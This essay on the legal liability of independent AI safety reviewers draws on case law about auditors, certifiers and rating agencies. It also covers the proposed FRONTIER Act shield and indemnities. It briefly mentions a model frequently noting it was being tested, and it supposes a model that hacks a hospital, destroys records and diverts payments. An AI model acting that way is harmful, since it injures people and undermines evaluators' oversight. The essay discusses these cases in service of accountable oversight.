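A reviewer who hasn't seen enough evidence to judge a model should be able to say so without approving or condemning it. Apollo Research did this with Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released on 5 February 2026. In *Scheming research*, Apollo's list of the models it has examined, the entry for that date says "We declined to provide any formal assessment" and gives no reason. According to Anthropic's system card for the model, Apollo's preliminary tests found no egregious misbehaviour, but the model mentioned being tested so often that Apollo thought it could learn little without substantial further experiments.

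Readers who saw only Apollo's entry might have assumed that the model had failed, that Apollo had run out of time or that the two organisations had quarrelled over terms. Financial auditors avoid this confusion by issuing an adverse opinion when they find the accounts materially wrong and a disclaimer of opinion when they can't get enough evidence to judge. They must give their reasons for a disclaimer. An AI review contract should give the reviewer the same choice and let her publish her reasons herself, so that readers don't have to rely on the developer's account.

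The contract should also require that the reviewer be paid her full fee if she declines in good faith to give an opinion. Apollo Research says it doesn't accept work that would result in a misrepresentation of its research, but a smaller organisation might struggle to keep to that rule if refusing meant forfeiting $300,000. Where release requires the reviewer's approval, the contract should state that declining to give an opinion does not count as approval.

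If a developer ends a review conducted on its premises early, the reviewer loses her evidence along with her access, and may be unable to defend the findings she has already reached. The Hugging Face investigators could read the logs only in OpenAI's offices, and in the monitoring exercise the evaluators' devices never left the building. The contract can require the developer to deposit a sealed copy of everything the reviewer examined with an independent custodian, who would keep it for two years and open it if the parties dispute a finding or a regulator asks to see it.

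## When a review body is liable for a wrong judgement

A reviewer may need that sealed copy to defend herself in court. She could be sued for clearing a model that then causes harm, objecting to a model that was safe, or disclosing something she should have kept confidential. Who would sue, and what they would have to prove, would depend on the error.

| Error | Who might sue | Ground | What they must prove |
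|---|---|---|---|
| Clearing a harmful model | The developer | Breach of contract or professional negligence | Her work fell below the required standard and caused the developer's loss |
| Clearing a harmful model | A customer or lender who trusted the report | Negligent misrepresentation | She made a false statement without reasonable grounds, meant it to guide people like them, and they lost money by reasonably relying on it |
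| Clearing a harmful model | Someone the model injured | Negligence | She owed that person a duty of care, broke it, and so caused the injury |
| Objecting to a safe model | The developer | Breach of contract or professional negligence | Careful work would have cleared the model, and the objection cost the developer money |
| Objecting to a safe model | The developer | Defamation or trade libel | She published a false statement of fact, usually knowing it was false or not caring |
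| Disclosing a secret | The developer | Breach of a confidentiality clause, or misuse of a trade secret | The information was confidential and she had no permission to disclose it |

A review body is rarely liable for an honest mistake. A reviewer who runs the tests a competent reviewer would run isn't negligent, even if she misses something.

A reviewer can't rely entirely on what other evaluators do. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) explains that American courts judge negligence by reasonable practice, which may be stricter than common practice. It cites a 1932 decision that faulted a tugboat for lacking a working radio receiver. Most tugs didn't carry one, but a receiver cost far less than the lost cargo. An AI reviewer who skips a cheap and obvious check could likewise be found negligent, even if her competitors skip it too. The paper also argues that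 voluntary standards can carry legal weight, so a court might well use the evaluators' own AEF-1 standard to decide what a careful reviewer would have done.

### Objecting to a safe model

Suppose a reviewer misreads a log and wrongly reports that a model escaped its test environment. The developer postpones the launch by six weeks and loses $200 million in sales. If her contract doesn't limit such claims, the developer could sue her for negligence. If she only advised, she could reply that the developer chose to wait. She wouldn't have that defence if the release needed her approval, so binding power makes this error more expensive for her.

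A published objection can also lead to a defamation suit, but American law makes such a suit hard to win. In 1970 the magazine *Consumer Reports* wrote that instruments heard through a Bose loudspeaker seemed to wander about the room. Bose sued, and the trial judge found that the magazine had knowingly published a false statement. The US Supreme Court sided with the magazine in 1984 because the evidence showed at most a badly worded description. A large AI developer suing over a report on its safety would probably have to meet the same standard of proof.

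If a reviewer wrongly delayed an AI model and patients waited longer for a drug as a result, the patients would have almost no chance of suing her successfully, because the law seldom imposes a duty to help strangers obtain a benefit.

### Disclosing a secret

If a footnote in a reviewer's report reveals how a developer rewards its agents during training, and a competitor copies the method, the developer could sue the reviewer for breach of the confidentiality clause without proving that she meant any harm. Under trade secret law, the developer would also have to show that it had taken reasonable steps to protect the information. A court could order the reviewer to remove the footnote, but only after the competitor had read it.

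Federal law protects a person who discloses a trade secret in confidence to a government official solely to report a suspected violation of law. This helps a reviewer who finds a developer breaking a safety statute. It may not help one who finds a dangerous model that breaks no law, which is quite possible because so few laws govern frontier models. That reviewer would have to rely on a contractual right to report.

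### What auditors owe to people who lose money

The most developed law on the first error, a false clearance, concerns financial auditors. For almost a century, courts have worried that one careless report could expose the auditor to claims from everyone who read it.

The classic statement of this fear is in the New York Court of Appeals' *Ultramares Corp. v. Touche* (1931). In 1924 the accounting firm Touche, Niven certified a balance sheet that put the net worth of Fred Stern & Co., a rubber importer, at about $1.07 million. The firm gave the company 32 signed copies to show to lenders and others. The company was in fact insolvent, and an employee had added $706,843 of invented sales to the ledger during the audit. The accountants apparently never checked the entry against the company's other books.

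A finance company called Ultramares lent Stern money after seeing one of the copies. Stern went bankrupt, and a jury awarded Ultramares $187,576 for the auditors' negligence. The court overturned the award. Touche knew that lenders would see its certificate but not which lenders or how much they would lend. Chief Judge Benjamin Cardozo wrote that liability for a mere blunder might expose accountants to claims "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class".

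The court still ordered a new trial of the fraud claim against Touche. The firm had certified as a fact that the balance sheet matched the company's books. Someone who says she knows a statement is true can be liable for deceit if it is false, even if she believed it. Very careless work can also be evidence that an expert never held the opinion she signed. Touche said it had sampled about 200 invoices, but it didn't claim that the sample included any of the 17 behind the invented sales.

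An AI reviewer should therefore be especially careful with simple statements of fact. If she writes "We tested the version that the developer will release" but tested an earlier version, that sentence may cause her more legal trouble than her conclusion, "We consider the safeguards adequate," which is an opinion.

Many American courts have since adopted a compromise from section 552 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, a summary of case law by the American Law Institute. Under this rule, a professional who carelessly supplies false information is liable for financial loss to a limited group. It consists of the people she intends to guide, or knows her client intends to guide, and they must have relied on the information in the transaction she had in mind or one much like it. The official commentary gives examples:

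- A client tells its auditor that it will use the audit to borrow $50,000. The auditor is answerable to the lender, even if the client names one bank and then borrows from another.
- The auditor agrees to the work on the understanding that only one named bank will receive the report. Other lenders who see it have no claim.
- The client mentions no particular use. A bank that later relies on the report has no claim, although the auditor knows that banks read such reports.

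Someone with a public duty to supply information is liable more widely, to the whole class of people the duty is meant to protect. A reviewer who reports under a statute could have this wider liability unless the statute says otherwise. The commentary excludes liability for information that someone gives purely as a favour. An unpaid reviewer, such as METR after the Hugging Face breach, could try to rely on this exclusion, but a claimant would reply that reviewing models is METR's profession.

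The California Supreme Court adopted the compromise in *Bily v. Arthur Young & Co* (1992). Arthur Young had approved Osborne Computer's 1982 accounts, which showed a profit of $69,000. An expert for the investors found more than 40 faults in the audit and put the true result at a loss of more than $3 million. One of Arthur Young's senior auditors had identified $1.3 million of unrecorded liabilities and recommended a warning letter to Osborne's board, but his superiors didn't send it.

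Osborne went bankrupt in September 1983. A jury rejected the investors' claims of fraud and negligent misrepresentation but awarded them about $4.3 million for professional negligence. The California Supreme Court reversed the award by five votes to two and set out who may sue an auditor:

| Claim against the auditor | Who may bring it |
|---|---|
| Negligence in carrying out the audit | The client only |
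| Negligent misrepresentation in the report | People who relied on the report in a transaction the auditor intended to influence |
| Fraud | Anyone the auditor could reasonably have foreseen would rely on the report |

The court reasoned that the client writes the accounts, supplies the information and decides who sees the report. When the client fails, the auditor is often the only solvent party left to sue. Investors can protect themselves by commissioning their own audit, demanding better terms or asking the auditor to report directly to them. The court also doubted that wider liability would improve audits much, and thought auditors might avoid young industries in which many companies fail. AI reviewers could likewise avoid the riskiest models.

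A reviewer who sends a report to a regulator can become liable to that regulator for errors in it. In the California Court of Appeal's *Arthur Andersen v. Superior Court (Quackenbush)* (1998), the state's insurance commissioner sued the auditor of a failed insurer. The court applied the *Bily* rule and let the claim continue because the auditor knew the commissioner would receive and use its report. An AI safety reviewer who files her findings with a government office should assume the office is one of her intended readers.

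A developer's sale of shares creates another risk. Under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, a professional who agrees to be named as the author of a report used in the registration statement can be liable to people who buy the shares. She has a defence if she investigated reasonably and had good reason to believe what she wrote. The *Bily* court noted that her exposure can't exceed the amount of the offering, but a frontier developer may raise tens of billions of dollars. An evaluator should weigh this risk carefully before letting a developer cite her work in a share offering.

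English law reaches much the same result by asking what the report was for. In *Caparo v. Dickman* (1990), Caparo had relied on the audited accounts of Fidelity, an electronics company, when it bought more Fidelity shares and then took the company over. The accounts showed a profit of £1.3 million, but Caparo said Fidelity had actually lost more than £400,000. The House of Lords held that the auditors owed Caparo no duty. The law requires an audit so that shareholders can collectively hold the directors to account, not to help an individual shareholder decide whether to buy more shares.

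In *Caparo*, the English judges looked for foreseeable harm, a close enough relationship between the parties, and a result that was fair, just and reasonable. The UK Supreme Court warned in 2018 against treating these as a checklist for every case and told courts to build on earlier decisions. Under *Caparo*, a bank that read a safety report while choosing a chatbot would probably have no claim against the review body if the report was written to help a developer's board decide on a release.

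### Why physical injury may be different

Lenders and investors choose to trust a document, but a person injured by an AI model may never have heard of the reviewer. In that case, the person cannot succeed in a claim for negligent misrepresentation but may still have a claim for ordinary negligence.

The *Ultramares* judgment contrasts a careless manufacturer, who sets a physical force in motion and can be liable to strangers it injures, with an accountant, who only circulates words. Another American judgment, excerpted in *Economic Harm*, applies traditional negligence principles when a professional's carelessness injures an outsider, but not when the outsider only loses money.

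If an inspector approves a faulty lift and it falls, the lift's capacity limits the number of claims, and the passengers could not have hired their own inspector before stepping in. But if an auditor approves false accounts, thousands of investors may lose money, and each could have spread the risk by buying other shares.

Part of this argument is weaker for frontier models, because an epidemic or a cyberattack could injure far more people than a lift accident could. A court facing 100,000 injury claims against a small nonprofit might become as worried about unlimited liability as Cardozo was, although the victims would still have had no practical way to protect themselves.

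Section 324A of the same Restatement covers people who take on work that protects others. It applies whether or not they are paid, so METR could not rely on having worked for nothing. Someone who provides a service that she should recognise as necessary for the protection of outsiders can be liable for physical harm to them or their property. She must have been careless, and the outsider must show one of the following:

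- her carelessness increased the risk of harm
- she had taken over a duty that her client owed to the outsider
- the harm happened because the client or the outsider relied on her work

The obvious way to hold an AI reviewer liable is through the developer's reliance on its judgement. A patient could argue that the developer released the model because the reviewer had said it was safe.

### Seals, ships and breast implants

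Product certifiers are a closer comparison than auditors, since they judge whether something is safe. In *Hanberry v. Hearst* (1969), a woman bought shoes advertised with the seal of *Good Housekeeping* magazine, slipped on a vinyl floor and was badly hurt. She said the shoes were dangerously slippery and that the magazine had tested them carelessly or not at all. A California appeal court allowed her to sue the publisher for negligent misrepresentation. The magazine had used its reputation to encourage people to buy the shoes, although it didn't make or sell them and couldn't have kept them out of shops.

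The ruling only allowed the case to go ahead, and it helps a buyer who saw the seal more than it helps a bystander. English law went further in *Perrett v. Collins* (1998). An inspector had certified a home-built aircraft as fit to fly, and it crashed, injuring a passenger. The Court of Appeal held that the inspector and the flying association he worked for owed the passenger a duty of care. It refused to apply the restrictive approach that the House of Lords had taken in the *Nicholas H*, an earlier case about a ship.

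The *Nicholas H* was carrying lead and zinc in 1986 when its hull cracked. A surveyor from the ship's classification society, a private body that inspects ships against technical rules, first recommended permanent repairs. When the shipowner resisted, he allowed the ship to continue after temporary repairs. It sank within days. The cargo was worth about $6 million, but the law limited what the cargo owners could recover from the shipowner to roughly $500,000, so they sued the society for the rest.

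In 1995 the House of Lords rejected the claim, with one judge dissenting. The majority accepted that the society's carelessness might have caused physical damage to the cargo, but thought it unfair to make the society pay. Shipping treaties already divided the risk between shipowners and cargo owners, who could insure against it. The society was also a non-profit body that promoted safety at sea, and the judges feared that liability would make such bodies more defensive.

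An AI nonprofit would surely cite this case. It would have more difficulty relying on the point about treaties, because no comparable system divides the losses from a frontier model between its developer and the public. The case also concerned lost metal, and the English courts were much less willing to protect the inspector in *Perrett*, where a person was hurt.

The breast implant litigation against TÜV Rheinland, a German testing company, shows what a court may expect of a certifier that a manufacturer has deceived. The French company PIP filled many of its implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical gel. PIP needed approval of its quality system to sell implants in Europe, and TÜV had given that approval as its notified body. TÜV's inspectors visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with advance notice.

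Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient, claimed €40,000 from TÜV. In case C-219/15, decided in 2017, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a notified body such as TÜV has no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or examine the manufacturer's business records. But once it has evidence that a device may not meet the requirements, it must do everything necessary to find out whether the approval can stand. The court left it to national law whether patients can claim compensation.

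Germany's highest civil court then dismissed Schmitt's claim, though in a later case in 2020 it accepted that a notified body can be liable to patients. France's highest court overturned a judgment in TÜV's favour in 2018, and in 2021 the Paris Court of Appeal found TÜV negligent towards many of the women who had sued. French judges paid particular attention to purchasing records, which showed that PIP had bought far too little approved gel for the number of implants it sold. An AI reviewer who notices a similar mismatch, such as a developer reporting many more agent runs than its logs contain, would be unwise to ignore it just because the contract didn't mention logs.

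### Review boards and rating agencies

Research participants have occasionally sued the boards that approved their studies. In 2001 patients from a melanoma vaccine trial at the University of Oklahoma sued individual members of the university's institutional review board. A federal judge dismissed the case the next year because the federal research rules do not give participants a right to sue. Participants could still bring claims under state negligence law. In 1995 an Illinois appeal court had held that a hospital could be liable after its board failed to ensure that a patient properly consented to an experimental lens implant.

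The hospital in Illinois owed a duty to its own patients and carried out part of that duty through its board. An outside AI reviewer has no patients, so the comparison is weaker. But claimants may name individuals as well as the organisation, as they did in the Oklahoma suit, so a mandate should make clear who pays for those individuals' defence.

Rating agencies have argued that their ratings are opinions about the future, and that the First Amendment protects them as it protects newspaper editorials. California's public pension fund, CalPERS, tested this argument after losing money on about $1.3 billion invested in three complicated, top-rated funds. In 2014 a California appeal court allowed its claim for negligent misrepresentation to continue against the agencies, which had rated the funds for a limited group of potential investors. Standard & Poor's later settled for $125 million and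 Moody's for $130 million, so no court decided whether they had been careless.

In 2012 an Australian federal judge held Standard & Poor's liable to thirteen local councils that had lost most of the money they invested in notes to which the agency had given its top rating. An appeal court agreed in 2014. The agency had accepted a figure for market volatility from the bank that designed the notes, without calculating it independently, and the figure was far too low. Standard & Poor's had no contract with the councils and didn't know which investors would buy the notes, but it knew that the bank wanted the rating to help sell them to investors like the councils.

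A review body gets only limited protection from calling its conclusion an opinion. In *Bily*, the California Supreme Court said that courts may treat an expert's deliberate opinion as a statement of fact when others reasonably rely on the expert's special knowledge. The defence is stronger for a publicly released report on a matter of public debate than for one a developer commissions to help it win customers.

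### A favourable report before a harmful release

These judgments concern other professions, so they can be applied to an AI reviewer only by analogy. Suppose a reviewer states in a published report that a model's safeguards against hacking are adequate, having carelessly failed to test the model with internet access. The developer releases the model, which breaks into a hospital's computer system and wipes $10 million worth of records. A patient dies because doctors can no longer see that he is allergic to a drug. A bank that bought the model after reading the report loses $3 million when the model sends payments to a criminal.

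The developer can sue the reviewer under their contract, subject to any limits in it. The bank must show that the reviewer meant her report to guide customers like the bank, or knew that the developer meant it to. If she merely put the report on her website, the bank will probably lose.

The hospital never read the report, so it would need to rely on section 324A or a similar rule, which requires physical harm. Courts have disagreed about whether destroyed data counts as damaged property or as a purely financial loss, so the hospital's $10 million claim could fail on this point alone.

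The patient's family has the strongest claim of any outsider, but it must prove that careful testing would have prevented the death. Suppose a proper test had a 70 percent chance of exposing the weakness. If the release needed the reviewer's approval, an adverse finding would almost certainly have stopped it, so careful testing would have had about a 70 percent chance of saving the patient. This meets the usual civil standard of more likely than not. If the reviewer only gave advice, and there was a 60 percent chance that the developer would have followed it, that chance falls to 42 percent and the family loses.

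A reviewer is easier to sue if the developer always follows her advice, because a claimant can use the developer's past decisions to show that it would have followed correct advice too. This isn't a reason to avoid a comply-or-explain rule, but the developer's written responses under that rule may become evidence against the reviewer.

| Change in the facts | The bank's claim | The family's claim |
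|---|---|---|
| Release needs the reviewer's approval | Little changes, since the bank must still have been an intended reader | Much stronger on causation |
| The report says she didn't test the model with internet access | Much weaker, because the bank had a warning | Somewhat weaker, because the developer had a warning too |
| She knew that the developer would send the report to banks | Much stronger | Little changes |
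| The developer hid a failed test and she had no reason to suspect it | Weaker, unless her own omission would have caused the loss anyway | Weaker, for the same reason |
| She knew that test results were missing and gave an unqualified opinion | Stronger, and possibly fraud if the bank's reliance was foreseeable | Stronger, because she ignored a warning sign |

A limit stated in the report has to be specific to be much use. The bank can't act on "AI testing is inherently uncertain", but if the reviewer writes "we did not test the model with internet access", the bank knows exactly what to ask the developer. Brundage and colleagues recommend that findings state the assumptions and conditions on which their validity depends, and that they lapse automatically when an important assumption no longer holds. If a report covers one version of a model with one set of safeguards, a developer that removes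 a safeguard the next week can't easily blame the reviewer.

A general disclaimer can defeat a claim for financial loss. In *Hedley Byrne v. Heller* (1963), an English advertising agency lost about £17,000 after relying on a bank's favourable reference for a client. The House of Lords accepted that a careless statement could create liability, but the agency's claim failed because the bank had given the reference "without responsibility". A disclaimer is less effective against a claim by a patient's family, since the patient never saw the review body's report or agreed to take the risk.

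If the developer withholds evidence, courts will probably ask what the reviewer knew and what she did about it. Touche's staff saw a large late entry in the ledger and didn't investigate it, and Standard & Poor's accepted a figure it could have calculated itself. But the investigators of the Hugging Face breach noticed gaps in OpenAI's transcripts and checked the final set against a separate record. If a reviewer can't get the missing evidence, declining to give an opinion protects outsiders and is her best legal defence. Apollo Research did this with Claude Opus 4.6.

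### Does an advisory role remove liability?

People who sit on advisory panels can't safely assume, as they sometimes do, that they won't be liable because someone else makes the decision. *Hanberry* alone shows this, and two later cases deal with the point more directly.

In *Beacon Residential etc. Assn. v. Skidmore, Owings & Merrill*, condominium owners sued the developer and two architectural firms, alleging that design defects made their homes unsafe and uninhabitable for significant parts of the year. The trial court applied *Bily* and dismissed the claim against the architects, who hadn't made the final decisions about how to build the homes. In 2014 the California Supreme Court ruled for the owners, holding that a project's principal architects owe future homeowners a duty of care even if they don't have the final say over construction. The court reasoned that the architects' work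 was closely connected to the defects and that ordinary home buyers can't protect themselves as investors can.

An AI evaluator who helps design a model's safeguards is in much the same position as an architect, while one who only tests the finished model is less closely involved. Goodfire will help OpenAI monitor and debug training runs, so it may face a greater risk of liability than a firm that only publishes test results.

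The other case concerned the American Association of Blood Banks, a voluntary body that accredited blood banks and recommended standards. In 1984 William Snyder contracted HIV from a transfusion during heart surgery in New Jersey. The association had not recommended a screening test that might have caught the infected blood. It argued that it owed him no duty, but New Jersey's Supreme Court upheld a jury's verdict against it in 1996, largely because blood banks relied so heavily on its recommendations. A California appeal court rejected a similar claim against the association in 1999, so liability can depend on the state.

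An advisory role helps protect a reviewer from liability, mainly by making causation harder to prove, but it protects her less as her advice becomes more influential. If every developer waits for METR's opinion before a release, a court may give very little weight to the fact that the contract describes that opinion as advice.

### What the FRONTIER Act would change

The FRONTIER Act would replace much of this law for licensed IVOs. Section 5(q) of the U.S. House of Representatives bill would give an IVO immunity under federal and state law from all claims for loss resulting from "the materialization of a catastrophic risk" of a model it assessed. The IVO would be immune even if its work was careless, as long as it held a licence when it made the assessment.

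The only exception is a federal claim for death or serious physical injury caused by wilful misconduct. The bill's definition of wilful misconduct comes from a law that protects makers of emergency medicines and vaccines. The IVO must have acted intentionally to achieve a wrongful purpose, knowingly without justification, and in disregard of a known or obvious risk so great that harm would very probably outweigh any benefit. The claimant must prove this by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than in an ordinary civil case. An IVO that met its obligations under the section and followed the Under Secretary's rules and recommendations can't be guilty of wilful misconduct.

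Claimants would also struggle to get evidence. They couldn't demand the IVO's documents until it had a reasonable opportunity to ask the court to dismiss the case, and if it did ask, they would have to wait for the ruling. They would therefore have to describe the IVO's state of mind convincingly before seeing any of its internal emails.

Suppose an IVO takes a bribe to approve a model, which then carries out an attack that kills 60 people and destroys $2 billion of hospital equipment. The victims' families could sue the IVO if they could meet this standard. The hospitals could recover nothing from it, because the exception doesn't cover property damage.

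Whether an IVO is immune after a smaller incident is less clear. The bill's definition of catastrophic risk refers to more than 50 casualties, so if a model kills three patients, their families could argue that no such risk materialised and that ordinary negligence law applies. The IVO would reply that the immunity also covers losses "relating to" such a risk. If the families are right, an IVO would face more legal risk from a small accident than from a disaster.

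The immunity doesn't seem to cover claims over the other two errors. If an IVO wrongly objects to a safe model, the developer's lost sales don't result from a catastrophe, and the same is normally true of losses from a leaked secret. An IVO deciding on a doubtful model would therefore know that the developer could sue it for objecting, while victims of a catastrophe could almost never sue it for approving. The bill partly corrects this imbalance by revoking an IVO's licence when models it verified turn out not to be safe enough. Lawmakers could reduce the imbalance further by also protecting IVOs from lawsuits over careful objections made in good faith.

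Other duties make honest reporting more likely. Under section 5(e), the IVO must describe any material limit on the access it received. Its lead official must sign a statement that the report is accurate and omits nothing material, and that the IVO was qualified and free of conflicts of interest. The bill forbids misrepresentations made knowingly, but its daily fines apply only to developers, so the main penalty for a dishonest IVO is losing its licence.

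The separate auditors who check whether developers follow their own frameworks get no immunity. Their job is narrower and safer than an IVO's, and it resembles a financial audit, for which courts already limit claims by outsiders. An IVO judges directly whether a model is safe enough, so it looks more like the inspector in *Perrett*. It is unclear whether a specialist subcontractor shares the IVO's immunity. The bill requires a subcontractor to "stand in the place of" the IVO, but the rest of that sentence mentions only obligations.

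The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office describes the IVOs' licences, access and reporting duties but doesn't mention their immunity. The June discussion draft already included a version of it, according to IAPP's *A view from DC*, which noted a "liability shield" for IVOs.

The case for a shield is that no reviewer could pay the damages from a catastrophe. A $1 billion judgment would be about 14 times METR's recent funding commitments of $71 million, and an organisation facing that risk might sensibly decide not to apply for a licence. The case against is that a shield protects a careless IVO as much as a careful one. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, makes the related criticism that the bill leaves the decision to release a dangerous model to a developer with a strong incentive to release it. An IVO's opinion would be one of the few checks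 on that decision, which is a reason to leave the IVO with some liability.

Brundage and colleagues propose a best-practice condition for safe harbours. Under it, an IVO that ran the required tests, stated its limits and pursued warning signs would be protected from liability even if its judgement turned out to be wrong, while one that skipped the tests would not. But best practice in this field is young and changes every few months, so the parties could spend years in court arguing about what it was on the day of the review. A regulator could avoid much of that argument by publishing a dated list of minimum steps and protecting any IVO that could show it had completed them. Trahan's rewrite of the bill could adopt such a condition.

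## Indemnities, insurance and immunity

A reviewer can get some protection from lawsuits without an act of Congress. She can ask the developer for an indemnity, limit the developer's own claims by contract, and buy insurance. But only immunity, which has to come from the law, would stop an injured outsider from suing her.

| Device | Who pays a successful outsider | Does it pay the reviewer's lawyers? | When it usually fails |
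|---|---|---|---|
| Indemnity | The reviewer, whom the developer reimburses | Only if the contract provides for it | The developer is insolvent, or the reviewer was grossly negligent or dishonest |
| Exculpation or a cap | The reviewer | No | Fraud or wilful harm and, in many American states, gross negligence |
| Insurance | The insurer, up to the policy limit | Usually | Deliberate wrongdoing, an excluded kind of loss, or a claim that arrives after the policy ends |
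| Immunity | Nobody on the reviewer's side | No, though it may end the case early | The statute's own exceptions apply |

### Paying the lawyers

Suppose a hospital sues a nonprofit evaluator that has $5 million in reserves. After two years, a jury finds that the evaluator did nothing wrong, but by then it has spent $3 million, or 60 percent of its reserves, on lawyers. American courts don't usually make the loser pay the winner's legal fees, and an indemnity that covers only damages would pay nothing because the jury awarded none.

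A developer's promise to reimburse legal costs at the end of a case doesn't help a nonprofit evaluator that runs out of money in the first year. The contract should require the developer to advance the costs as they fall due. In return, the evaluator can promise to repay them if a court finds that its conduct fell outside the indemnity.

A developer that pays for a reviewer's legal defence will generally want to choose her lawyer. This creates a conflict of interest if her best defence is that the developer hid a failed test from her. She needs her own lawyer, and the developer's duty to pay should continue even if that lawyer blames the developer.

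### Which kinds of fault an indemnity leaves out

Most indemnities exclude serious misconduct, but they differ on how serious it has to be. Suppose a review plan contains ten tests. A reviewer who carelessly forgets one has probably been negligent. If she runs none and signs the report anyway, a court may well call that gross negligence, an extreme departure from ordinary care. If she sees the model fail a test and reports that it passed, she has committed fraud.

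An indemnity that excludes ordinary negligence gives a reviewer almost no protection, because an injured outsider would normally have to prove negligence to win a claim against her. It would pay for her lawyers if she won, but she would have to cover the costs herself if she lost.

### Trial sponsors protect their monitoring committees

The doctors and statisticians who monitor a clinical trial usually receive a fee for each meeting or hour, and few would sensibly risk their savings for it. But *Liability issues for data monitoring committee members* (DeMets, Fleming and colleagues, 2004) warned that members could be legally liable for their work and that some contracts with drug companies protected only the company. Government-sponsored trials typically had no signed agreement.

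*Data Monitoring Committees* (Fleming, Ellenberg and DeMets, 2018) includes a model clause under which the sponsor covers third-party claims against a committee member, including losses and reasonable legal fees, unless a court finds that they resulted from the member's gross negligence, wilful misconduct or fraud. The member must report a claim promptly, help with the defence and get the sponsor's consent before settling. The protection continues after the contract ends.

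By 2018 more sponsors were indemnifying members, though very often only those who asked. Members need to ask because they aren't the sponsor's employees, and many universities treat the work as outside their own responsibilities. The Antideficiency Act forbids the US National Institutes of Health to indemnify people outside the government, and it would probably also stop a federal AI office from indemnifying a panel of outside experts.

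The model clause does not cover claims by the sponsor. This matters most when a committee wants to contradict the sponsor in public. Fleming and colleagues point out that members who do so risk a lawsuit, partly because their confidentiality duties usually outlast the trial. They suggest that an impartial mediator could hear both sides and decide what the public should learn. An AI reviewer with the same indemnity would be covered if a hospital sued her but not if a developer sued her over a critical report, so she would also need the developer to promise not to sue.

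The consent rule can also give the developer a reason to refuse a reasonable settlement. Suppose a hospital offers to settle with the reviewer for $8 million. If the developer refuses and the court then finds gross negligence, the developer owes nothing under the indemnity. A contract can remove this incentive by making a developer that rejects a reasonable settlement pay whatever the court awards, even if the reviewer was grossly negligent.

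### Auditors may not accept the same promise

According to SEC staff in *Application of the Commission's Rules on Auditor Independence* (2017), an accountant is not independent if an audit client makes a similar promise to protect it from liability for the accountant's own negligence. The staff also object to a clause that covers only losses from knowing misrepresentations by the client's managers. These staff views are not formal rules.

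According to older SEC guidance, which the law firm Norris McLaughlin quotes, an indemnity for negligence removes or greatly weakens "one of the major stimuli to objective and unbiased consideration" of the client's affairs. The concern is that an auditor who won't have to pay for mistakes will check less carefully.

The objection to the narrower clause is harder to accept, because it seems fair for a company to pay if its managers forge invoices and deceive a competent auditor. A critic in JD Supra argues that the staff's 2004 answer radically expanded the older rule, which covered only the auditor's own negligence.

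In May 2024, a federal judge in Florida allowed the SEC to continue its case against the accounting firm Prager Metis. The SEC had sued the firm for having its clients indemnify it against losses from false or incomplete information they supplied. The firm replied that most of its contracts gave it no protection if it had been negligent. The judge found that even this narrower clause could weaken the firm's incentive to investigate what its clients told it, according to the Auditor Liability Bulletin's *Court Denies Motion to Dismiss SEC Claims for Independence Violations* (2024). Two of the firm's partners had voiced concern about the clauses, and the national audit overseer had also warned the firm.

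Prager Metis settled that September, so the issue did not go to trial. According to SEC (2024), more than 200 audits, reviews and examinations were affected. The firm agreed to pay $1 million in penalties and $205,000 in repaid fees and interest.

The judge's reasoning applies quite well to AI. If OpenAI had promised to pay for any loss from incomplete data, the Hugging Face investigators would have had less reason to check its transcripts for gaps.

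The SEC has also objected to clients paying their auditors' legal costs. It argued that Berman & Co. lost its independence as auditor of MusclePharm, a maker of sports supplements, because MusclePharm had agreed to reimburse the firm's legal costs in an SEC investigation. A commentator writing for BNA replied that the SEC had confused reimbursement with indemnification. The distinction is useful for a small evaluator, because having its defence costs covered lets it stay in business long enough to answer a claim, while it still has to pay damages if it was careless.

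### Pension law asks whose money it is

American pension law takes a middle position. Section 410 of ERISA, which FindLaw's *Exculpatory provisions; insurance* reproduces, voids most terms that relieve a fiduciary of liability but allows insurance. Fiduciaries may buy their own, and an employer may buy it for them. The pension plan may buy a policy only if the insurer can recover from a fiduciary who breached her duty.

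The Department of Labor's *Interpretive bulletin relating to indemnification of fiduciaries* (1975) likewise allows an employer to indemnify a fiduciary of its workers' plan but bars the plan from doing so.

Suppose a fiduciary carelessly loses $2 million of the savers' money. If the plan had indemnified him, he would repay the $2 million and the plan would give it back to him, so the savers would recover nothing. If the employer had indemnified him, the savers would keep the $2 million.

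Benefits Magazine (2011) noted that the bulletin left open whether a plan that can't indemnify a fiduciary could still advance his defence costs. In a related case in 2009, a federal appeal court stopped a company from paying its former executives' legal costs. The company had sold its business and belonged entirely to its workers' pension plan, and the court found that the money would really have come from the workers. The Labor Department has since argued in other cases that indemnities from companies with employee-ownership plans are void, according to NCEO's *DOL Seeks to Void Fiduciary Indemnification*.

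The distinction in the pension approach is useful for AI contracts. If a developer indemnifies a reviewer against a hospital's claim, the hospital gets paid and the reviewer remains legally responsible. But a developer that promises to cover its own claims against her has excused her from liability for them. Even the first kind of indemnity can hurt the hospital if the developer is close to bankruptcy, because money spent on the reviewer's lawyers leaves less for the people the developer's model injured.

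### Which approach fits which reviewer

A volunteer panel should follow the clinical trial model. Panel members earn little from the work and can't spread the risk over many clients, so the threat of a lawsuit would probably drive good people away before it made those who stayed more careful. The indemnity should cover ordinary negligence, and the developer should advance defence costs.

A large paid firm should follow the audit model because it can set its fee to reflect the risk, buy insurance and absorb a loss. Accenture, whose annual revenue is around $70 billion, doesn't need Anthropic to pay for its mistakes. But Accenture's evaluators work for its subsidiary Faculty, and an injured outsider who won a judgment against Faculty couldn't automatically collect from Accenture. A mandate for a subsidiary should therefore require the parent company to guarantee its liabilities.

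The nonprofit evaluator is the difficult case. It does paid or donor-funded professional work, as an auditor does, but it may have little more money than a volunteer panel. The SEC's argument about incentives is also weaker once a possible judgment exceeds everything the evaluator owns, because if a $10 million judgment would already destroy an organisation, the threat of a $50 million one adds no further deterrent.

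That suggests a layered arrangement. The nonprofit evaluator pays the first part of any loss itself, say $250,000, so it still has a reason to be careful. Its insurance pays next, and the developer's indemnity covers claims above the insurance limit, which makes injured outsiders more likely to be compensated.

An indemnity from the developer still leaves the nonprofit financially tied to it, so the nonprofit should publish the indemnity alongside its other conflicts of interest. The developer could use the indemnity to put pressure on the nonprofit if it can decide after a bad report whether to honour it, so the contract should state that the indemnity applies whatever the nonprofit concludes. An indemnity from a pooled industry fund would be better if the developers don't control the fund.

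### Reading the insurance policy

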